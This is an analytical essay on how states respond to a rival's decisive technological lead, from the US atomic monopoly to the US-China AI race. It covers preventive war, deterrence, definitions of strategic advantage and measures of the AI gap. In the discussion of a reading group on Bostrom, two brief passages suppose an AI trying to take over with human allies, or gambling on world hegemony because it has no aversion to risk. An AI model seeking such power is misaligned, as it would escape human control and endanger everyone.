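# Do states tolerate a rival's decisive technological lead? Preventive war, catching up and strategic monopoly, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

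## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

When one state acquires a powerful technology before any other, its rivals have to decide how to respond. In 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Every other government could accept the American monopoly, build its own bomb, join with others for protection, or look for ways to make the bomb matter less. The United States also had to decide how far it would go to remain the only nuclear power.

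Some analysts expect advanced artificial intelligence to put states in the same position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the early pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to a standoff in which each side could destroy the other. They predict that if one state now races for sole control of the most capable AI, its rivals "will not sit by quietly". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful, because an AI advantage large enough to dominate other great powers may prove technically impossible. But they add that a government that believes a rival is about to gain such an advantage might take extreme measures to stop it, even if the belief is wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers commissioned jointly by Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania,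 and RAND, an American research organisation.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developing and running such systems takes computing power, or "compute", which at the frontier means many thousands of advanced chips in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium in the nuclear age, a scarce input that states can count, trade and withhold.

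In the United States, companies rather than the government build these systems. Patell and Guest still think a company's lead can count as a country's, because the government can buy the capability and may draw closer to the companies in future, and because foreign governments may assume the two are closer than they are. When DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, produced a program with superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the laboratory's abilities to American state power.

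### Why states watch one another's power

A state that fears a neighbour has no police to call. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of a common authority, not disorder. Under anarchy a state's safety depends largely on its own strength and whatever help it can find, so it has reason to care about relative power, meaning its strength compared with that of other states. A state can grow stronger in absolute terms and still lose relative power. If two states start equally wealthy and one grows at 2 per cent a year while the other grows at 6, after ten years the slower state is about 22 per cent richer than it was but only about two-thirds as rich as its rival.

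"Balance of power" can mean the distribution of power among states at a given moment, as in "a shift in the balance of power". It is also the name of a theory that states tend to counter any power that threatens to dominate them, either by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). The theory's best-known modern version comes from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism. According to a summary on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Waltz argues that anarchy inclines states to behave in ways that repeatedly produce balances over time.

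Waltz describes a long-run tendency. He does not specify how fast states balance, which states do it, or whether it involves war, and other realists reject his account of how world politics works. If balancing were quick and certain, no technological lead could turn into lasting dominance. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether balancing is quick enough when the technology changes in months.

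### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state that fears a rival's strength may consider striking first for either of two reasons. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), the preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, which Israel's leaders launched to avert an assault they expected from their neighbours. A preventive attack responds to a more distant danger, and the report describes the attacker as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981, for example, to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons in the future.

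Preemption and preventive war require different knowledge. A government that fears an imminent attack can try to count forces that already exist, but judging whether the enemy intends to use them is harder. A government considering preventive war has to forecast what its rival will be able to do years from now, and RAND observes that its view of the rival's intentions tends to rest on general beliefs about the regime or its leaders, with little specific intelligence. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes the two by who has chosen war. In preemption the enemy has already chosen it, while preventive war is "a war of discretion" that involves more guesswork the more distant the danger is.

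Preemptive wars are very rare. RAND describes the Six-Day War as arguably the only clear case in a century, but lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 that one side began because it saw a chance to prevent its own relative decline. Gray finds prevention among the motives of nearly every war. The two claims are compatible, because a motive can be present without being decisive, but they give very different impressions of how dangerous a shift in power is.

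The distinction also matters in law. On RAND's reading, international law accepts truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive attack. (Gray thinks the right of self-defence covers both, and admits that the law then places no real limit on the use of force.) A government planning a preventive war therefore has an incentive to call it preemptive. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, describe how officials under President George W. Bush did so in 2002 and 2003, when they spoke of "preemption" while preparing a preventive war against Iraq. Writing on AI can also blur the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage of a rival's AI project "preventive" in one passage, and in another they warn that a government-run AI compound would be open to "preemptive attack". Such an attack would be preventive unless the compound's owner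 was itself about to strike.

The political scientist Jack Levy, whom RAND quotes, defines preventive war as a war fought now to avoid the risks of war under worse circumstances later. A state may fight one to stop a rival from pulling ahead or from catching up. RAND's own definition is narrower and covers only a state that strikes to avoid being attacked later, so it would exclude a leader that bombed a rival's laboratories merely to stay ahead. The wider definition suits technological leads better, because a government that fears decline usually fears what others will do to it afterwards, and some theorists, including John Mearsheimer, see no real difference between defending a state's power and defending its security.

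### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence usually rests on a threat to respond to an attack by destroying something the attacker cannot bear to lose. The threat only works if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive the attack.

Albert Wohlstetter, a theorist who worked on this problem in the 1950s, saw that the American force of the time might not meet the condition. The United States could then deliver nuclear weapons only by bomber, and many of its bombers were at bases close to the Soviet Union. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have reasoned that an American strike was coming and that they would suffer less if they destroyed the bombers on the ground. Weapons this vulnerable frighten an opponent without deterring it, and they give it a reason to strike.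 Wohlstetter's remedy was a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can absorb an attack and still retaliate.

A disarming first strike, the opposite of a secure second strike, is an attack that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It has to be almost perfect to succeed. If a state has 200 warheads and its enemy destroys 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack, the remaining ten could destroy ten cities. The attacker can try to shoot down whatever the victim launches with missile defences, so defences can threaten deterrence as much as offensive weapons do. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept each side vulnerable to the other. This condition is called mutual assured destruction.

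All this makes it hard for any new technology to let one state dominate the rest. Patell and Guest argue that the leader would have to reduce the damage it expects from retaliation below a level it regards as disastrous, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Deterrence also protects a leader that has nuclear weapons, because a rival that bombed its data centres would risk nuclear escalation. Patell and Guest warn, however, that a government might take that risk if it believed its country's survival was at stake.

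### What each side can do

A state that has fallen behind, or expects to, has six broad responses.

- It can accept the lead. This need not be surrender. A government may doubt that the leader will ever be able to dominate it, may trust the leader not to try, or may expect the lead to be short.
- It can catch up, by developing the technology itself, buying it, or stealing the knowledge it needs. In balance-of-power terms this is internal balancing.
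- It can ally with other states, pooling strength with those who share its fear. This is external balancing.
- It can work around the lead by investing in something the leader's technology does not cancel. A country with weaker AI might, for instance, rely on a larger nuclear arsenal.
- It can obstruct the leader short of open force. In the case of AI, Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who tamper with training data and hackers who quietly degrade a system while it is learning.
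- It can attack, with strikes on the facilities that produce the technology or with a wider war.

Governments can combine these responses, and a state that is trying to catch up has an interest in slowing the leader. The line between obstruction and attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an escalation from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to general hostilities. A cyberattack that openly shuts down a data centre's power supply is close to the line, and the two governments may well disagree about whether it is obstruction or attack.

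The leading state has three responses of its own. It can deny its rivals the materials, equipment or knowledge they need to catch up; for AI, the main candidate is advanced chips. It can attack a rival that is getting close. Or it can reassure the others that its lead does not endanger them. Patell and Guest call one form of this "restraint", in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy, and would try to make them believe it. Denial and reassurance are hard to pursue together, because cutting off a country's supplies gives it another reason to distrust any promise.

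### Two questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether the world would tolerate a technological monopoly may want to know whether the states behind will stop one from forming, by catching up, allying, obstructing or attacking. Or they may want to know whether the state ahead will use force to keep a monopoly it already has. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary on the website of an Argentine defence university, raises both questions about the United States and China: how would their leaders respond if the other country were about to reach AGI first, and how would they respond if they got there first and then faced a challenge?

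Much of the writing on AI has focused on the states that are behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals will disable a project that threatens them, and that the prospect of this will deter anyone from trying for a monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "threat of sabotage", but adds that it stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects and reach them. Burdette and Demelash, who consider both the leading state and those behind it, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

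There are reasons to expect the answers to differ. Before a monopoly exists, nobody knows whether the technology will do what its promoters claim, so a rival that attacks must accept the certain losses of war to avoid an uncertain one. Once the technology works, the leader knows what it has and may be able to fight with it, so it may expect to lose less in a war. But a leader that already feels secure may see little need to fight. Evidence on one question can therefore mislead if used to answer the other. For example, RAND's list of cases includes American consideration of preventive attack on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955, which ended without an attack. That is evidence about a leader's willingness to fight for its position, but it doesn't show how the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb.

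## What a lead, a decisive advantage and a strategic monopoly are

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and was years ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear technology. People still disagree about whether those bombs would have let it impose its will on the Soviets, partly because writers use "lead", "superiority", "dominance" and "monopoly" for very different strategic positions.

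A lead is the distance, in time or capability, between the most advanced state and the next. A state has a weapon monopoly when it is the only one with a given technology. A state can have either and still be unable to defeat its rivals. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its power.

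### The definitions in use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it, as quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage and never use it. Bostrom calls the outcome a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. According to Dialogue Review, the United States could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to make itself a singleton in the late 1940s. It did not do so, but under Bostrom's definition that doesn't settle whether it had a decisive advantage.

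Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays in place. A state with a "strategic monopoly" on power has also upset the nuclear balance and can decide its rivals' fate.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss the "decisive military advantage" that superintelligence might give one state over states without it. They think this would require a very fast leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The new capability would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. In their example, the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China, but it avoids one because it will not risk losing a major city. Their standard therefore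 requires more than the ability to win a war. It requires less than Bostrom's, since a state could be able to defeat every rival and still be unable to govern the world.

Patell and Guest, following forthcoming work by Coates, say a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and "sustain that position indefinitely". Requiring the advantage to last indefinitely makes the definition much more demanding, and Patell and Guest do not apply it consistently. They later suggest that adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary.

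Authors also disagree about how much the leader can lose in a conflict and still count as having a decisive advantage. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires that a state be able to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leader could neutralise its opponents with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain an unassailable world order. Delaney says a state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants, while a state with an "overwhelming" advantage also gets it with negligible losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might defeat China and still lose cities to the surviving part of China's arsenal. Katzke and Futerman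 would not call that position decisive.

Some of the best-known phrases in the debate are vaguer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That reads a lot into Amodei's phrase, since a state can have robust military superiority over another and still never dare to attack it.

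A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for a state to settle a conflict over vital interests in its favour, with losses it would accept. The advantage may be over a single rival, and it may be brief. A state has a strategic monopoly when its rivals have no effective means left to resist it.

### Four tests

One can judge whether a lead amounts to a decisive advantage or a strategic monopoly by asking whether only the leader has the technology, whether the leader can turn it into military or economic power, whether the leader could use that power without unacceptable losses, and whether the advantage lasts.

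How exclusive a technology's benefits are depends on whether rivals can find a substitute for it, as well as whether they can copy it. Katzke and Futerman observe that several narrow AI systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring an economy benefits similar to those of AGI. A country with such systems would then lose less by not having AGI.

Conversion has two stages, from technology to military strength and from military strength to political results. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that AI "wonder weapons" would give their owner a significant advantage, but argues that they would not remove the limits on turning military capability into political outcomes. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political order it wanted. Afghanistan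 and Iraq are weaker evidence than they seem, because American forces removed both governments within weeks or months and failed at what came afterwards. A government worried about its own survival will not be much reassured that the invader might struggle to run the country later.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to illustrate what superintelligence could do, but the example raises the same problem. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as clear cases, since each time a few hundred men with better technology had defeated an empire of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had also relied on hostages, diseases they carried by accident, and many local allies. A later participant answered that an AI trying to take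 over would have human allies too. That is a fair reply, but it makes the advantage depend on politics among the weaker parties, which technology alone does not decide.

The cost test is the hardest to pass against a nuclear power. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of missing each one no higher than about one in 20,000. Real failures would come in clusters, because one undetected submarine carries many warheads. The chance of a perfect strike could therefore be higher than this calculation suggests, but a failed strike could also leave far more than one or two warheads.

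How much damage is bearable depends on who is deciding. A comment in the online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the United States held back from a first strike after 1945 because killing millions without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, and concludes that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on one's values. In KatjaGrace's reading group, another participant thought that a government offered even odds of world hegemony or destruction would probably refuse, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might accept. So the same weapons can give a decisive advantage to a ruthless government but not to a cautious one. Rivals have to guess which kind of government they face, and that can change with the next leader.

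Duration matters because military advantages are relative to what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive advantage could make its dominance permanent by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. A temporary decisive advantage can become a strategic monopoly in this way, but only if the leader chooses to act before the advantage ends.

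### The tests applied

In the first case, a state is the only one with a powerful weapon but has few of them, as was true of the United States just after 1945. The technology is exclusive, but the state may not be able to convert it into dominance, because a handful of bombs may not defeat a large country. One of KatjaGrace's readers thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it rapidly built more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a very large part of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Both were guessing about a war that never happened, but the second reader's argument shows why sole possession of a weapon may not be decisive.

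The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer anyone, and *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview with two analysts, attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints. If that is right, the advantage failed the cost test. If a few bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, it failed the conversion test. Both explanations are consistent with the absence of an attack, but they have different implications for the next monopoly, because a better weapon would remove the practical obstacle but not the moral one.

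A temporary lead in a technology that spreads may also be too short to be decisive. Suppose the leader makes a discovery and needs five years to turn it into usable weapons. Its rival makes the same discovery two years later but, with a proven example to copy, needs only four years to build the weapons. The leader then has them to itself for one year, half the original lead. The lead is decisive only if the leader can win what it wants within that year. Katzke and Futerman add that when a technology spreads gradually through economies, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that leads in developing it may not gain a decisive advantage. Other states can develop and adopt it too, and may use it better.

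A short window is more dangerous when the rival is vulnerable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a mature intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became harder to destroy, and Soviet leaders to strike before the Americans did. The essay argues that technology actually advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate.

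Once a rival has a secure second strike, even an enormously superior state would risk devastating retaliation if it attacked. According to *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010), deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union depended by the 1970s on each side's ability to devastate the other, and additional warheads did not change that.

### Superiority and primacy

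Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about the positions between rough equality and a strategic monopoly. Nuclear superiority means having a larger or technologically better arsenal than a rival. Nuclear primacy, as the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press defined it in 2006, means being able to carry out a disarming first strike against the rival. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, use the two terms interchangeably, but a state can have far more warheads than its rival and still be unable to find and destroy the rival's submarines. Damage limitation, the ability to reduce the harm from the enemy's retaliation, lies between superiority and primacy.

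Scholars disagree about whether nuclear superiority is useful for anything beyond deterrence, particularly for compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something or to stop doing it. Preble and Ruiz name Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) as perhaps the most explicit recent defence of the view that superiority matters. Supporters of this view hold that the stronger side can threaten escalation more credibly and so win concessions in a crisis. Preble and Ruiz answer that effective deterrence requires only "sufficiency", meaning a secure second strike. In their view, anything more signals offensive intent and prompts rivals to build more weapons. They examine crises that Kroenig's side cites as evidence, from Cuba in 1962 to the India-Pakistan conflict at Kargil, and conclude that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best.

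Preble and Ruiz limit their argument to deterring a nuclear attack on a state's own homeland. They leave aside threats to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally, where they concede that the line between deterring and compelling often blurs. A state that wanted to dominate others might well begin with a rival's allies or a disputed territory, and their case against superiority is weaker there. Superiority could then bring the state limited gains without giving it any way to end the rival's independence.

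Subnuclear dominance is open to a similar doubt. One of the possible instruments Hendrycks and colleagues list is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. A victim that still controlled nuclear weapons might well consider such an attack reason enough to use them. The leader would therefore be dominant only while it kept the harm below the level that would provoke a nuclear response, and it could not be sure where that level was.

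Primacy comes much closer to a strategic monopoly, because it would remove the main obstacle to attack. It is also hard to keep. Preble and Ruiz object that its advocates assume other nuclear powers will do nothing in response, when they could build more warheads or hide them better. Lieber and Press acknowledged in 2006 that an adversary that feared an American first strike might act rashly and cause the conflict that primacy was supposed to prevent.

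### Whether "monopoly" is the right word

In economics a monopolist is the only seller of a good that has no close substitute. It can raise its price because buyers cannot go elsewhere, but they can still buy less or do without. The law also forbids the monopolist and any would-be competitor from burning down each other's factories.

Unlike a firm with a monopoly, a state with exclusive weapons does not need customers, and under anarchy no court prevents an attack by either side. The word "monopoly" also encourages people to infer from "only one state has this" that "nobody can resist this state". Hendrycks and colleagues come close to making this inference when they write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spaniards were to the Aztecs.

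Being the only state with a weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategic monopoly. The only state with the atomic bomb might still be unable to defeat a large army with it. If several states had nuclear weapons, but one could find and destroy all the others' before they were launched, its rivals could not resist it unless they had some other defence.

The economic analogy is more helpful on substitutes. A monopolist's power depends partly on what its customers could use instead, just as the power of a state with an exclusive technology depends partly on what its rivals could fight with instead. For a country without advanced AI, the most important substitute would be a nuclear arsenal that still works.

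## How a lead is measured, and how it has been misjudged

A government has to compare a rival's strength with its own to judge whether the rival could dominate it. It can count people, steelworks and missile silos fairly well, but a technological lead depends mostly on things that are harder to estimate, such as whether a warhead would hit its target or what a laboratory will produce next year.

### National power

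Many studies of war measure national power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). A country's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For country *i*,

CINCᵢ = (1/6) × Σₖ (xᵢₖ / Xₖ)

where xᵢₖ is the country's amount of item *k*, Xₖ is the world total, and *k* runs over the six items. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* contains scores for the years 1816 to 2022.

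CINC is a reasonable guide to the resources a country could commit to a long industrial war. Its six items have equal weight, so a country that raises its share of world steel output by 12 percentage points gains two points, the same as if it had raised its share of military spending by 12. The index has no term for the quality of an army or for nuclear weapons, so the American score for 1945 would have been almost the same if the Manhattan Project had failed. Duck of Minerva discusses the political scientist Phil Arena's complaint that the United States had fallen behind China on CINC, which few if any observers of world politics would have accepted. The index also counts the resources a country consumes as strengths, so a country could improve its score by making enemies and then raising a huge, fuel-intensive army to fight them.

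Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that measures like this exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries because they count gross resources. A country has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use anything against a rival. As a proxy for what is left, he multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per head. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $5,000 a year, and another has 100 million who each produce $50,000. Their GDPs are equal, but the second's score is ten times as high.

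According to Beckley, this measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross indicators do. By this measure, the American lead over other countries is also much larger than people usually assume. Past wars are a sensible test, but most involved no nuclear weapons, and GDP doesn't show whether a country has any. North Korea scores close to zero on Beckley's measure and can still threaten to destroy a city. Some other indices include nuclear weapons on a logarithmic scale, so the thousandth warhead adds much less than the tenth.

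### Nuclear advantage

The simplest measure of nuclear advantage is the number of warheads, or of the missiles and bombers that carry them, but a count doesn't show how many weapons would survive an attack. In 1962 the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy had to reckon with losing American cities if the Cuban missile crisis ended in war.

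Analysts estimate the survivors with attack models. The chance that one warhead destroys a hardened target such as a missile silo is roughly

p = r × (1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²))

where r is the chance that the weapon works at all, LR is the distance within which its explosion would destroy the target, and CEP ("circular error probable") is the distance from the aim point within which half of such warheads land. If the attacker sends n warheads and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying the target is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

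A warhead that is 80 per cent reliable, with a lethal distance of 200 metres and a CEP of 100 metres, has a 75 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Two such warheads have a 94 per cent chance. Attacking 100 silos with two warheads each would leave about six standing on average. With a CEP of 200 metres, the same attack would leave about 36. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore change the nuclear balance a great deal even if the number of weapons stays the same.

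In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) applied a model of this kind to an American surprise attack on Russia. The model's inputs were the location and hardness of the Russian targets and the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of the American weapons. They concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, because its arsenal had steadily improved while Russia's had sharply eroded and China was modernising very slowly. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), their shorter article for a general audience, reported that the modelled attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile, even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable.

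These checks test the hardware, but the result depends far more on surprise. If Russian leaders had ten minutes' warning and launched their missiles, American warheads would hit empty silos, however accurate they were. Russia also rarely had missile submarines at sea at the time, but a worried government could change that. Lieber and Press have since argued that they had, if anything, underestimated the improvement in American forces.

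*Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk 2006) reports that commentators in Russia quickly dismissed the argument as illogical and its method as questionable. They also thought it was irresponsible to publish it, and speculated about why anyone had. So although they did not believe the calculation, they still worried about what it revealed about American intentions.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Researchers measure a lead in AI by giving models standard tests, or benchmarks, and comparing the scores. To express the gap in months, they count back from the release of the follower's best model to the release of the leader's first model that was as good. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two models that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 score slightly higher,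 so DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. That estimate is uncertain, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a range of 141.0 to 147.2. The gap would be nearer five months at the top of that range and ten months or more at the bottom.

Some estimates compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and sells access. The two comparisons overlap because in 2026 the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed models American. They aren't identical, because OpenAI has released open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

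The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluation centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave the five fields equal weight (CAISI, 2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's October 2026 analysis of scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark.

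| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
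| Barry | Best open-weight model and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model, LiveBench | October 2026 | 3 per cent |

In late October 2026, the top four models on Epoch's general index were all American. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 166.

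### Why the published gaps disagree

The measured size of a lead depends heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its benchmarks, some of them unpublished, before it saw the results. The model got 90 per cent on a well-known public test of graduate-level science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, it got 44 per cent against 60. A company can prepare its model for a public test, on purpose or by accident, and this makes the model look stronger than it is on unfamiliar work. CAISI belongs to the American government, so its figures also deserve some suspicion, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

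Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The report compares scores from Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer (Rogelberg, 2026). If the better model scores 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answers about 56 per cent of the time. Those votes reflect users' preferences on the questions they happen to ask, and don't measure how the two models would do on a problem that takes a skilled person a week. The zero on Arena's scale is also arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any model.

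A different problem arises with LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. When leading models approach the maximum score on a test, one can't beat another by much, and the difference is easier to see in the number of mistakes they make. A model that scores 98 out of 100 makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96.

CAISI's scale avoids part of this. It treats the models as students and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

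P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

It then converts ability into points, with every 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. Readers will form very different impressions of a competitor depending on whether it is described as "eight months behind" or "3 per cent behind".

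The gap also varies with the skill. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a program that users see. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that it trailed them in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It was also given 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and they describe the results as preliminary.

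The size of a lead also depends on when it is measured, since one release can narrow the gap and the next can widen it. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the testing site Artificial Analysis but had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that China was closing in, but in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap might grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightened its limits on chips and on copying.

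The copying is done by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the gap in months shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow a model they have access to, and is a poor guide to how long they would need without that access. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

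### What a lead in months is worth

A four-month lead can be large or small depending on how quickly capability grows. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2⁴, or 16, times as capable.

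This calculation assumes that the follower stays four months behind. When the leader speeds up, the follower has to speed up by the same amount four months later. It might do this by copying the leader's methods, but it might not, particularly if the leader sped up by using its own AI to do AI research and keeps that AI to itself.

A published gap measured in months can stay the same for months while the leader's real advantage grows very quickly. Suppose the leader's capability is 2 and the follower's is 1, and both double every four months. The leader then starts to double every month while the follower carries on as before. Four months later the leader is at 32 and the follower at 2, so the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. But the leader was at 2 only four months earlier, so the measured gap is still four months. After another four months the factor is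 128 and the measured gap is seven months.

Capability has no natural unit. Doubling the length of the tasks a model completes, or the odds that it solves a given problem, does not necessarily double a country's military power.

### Computing power and adoption

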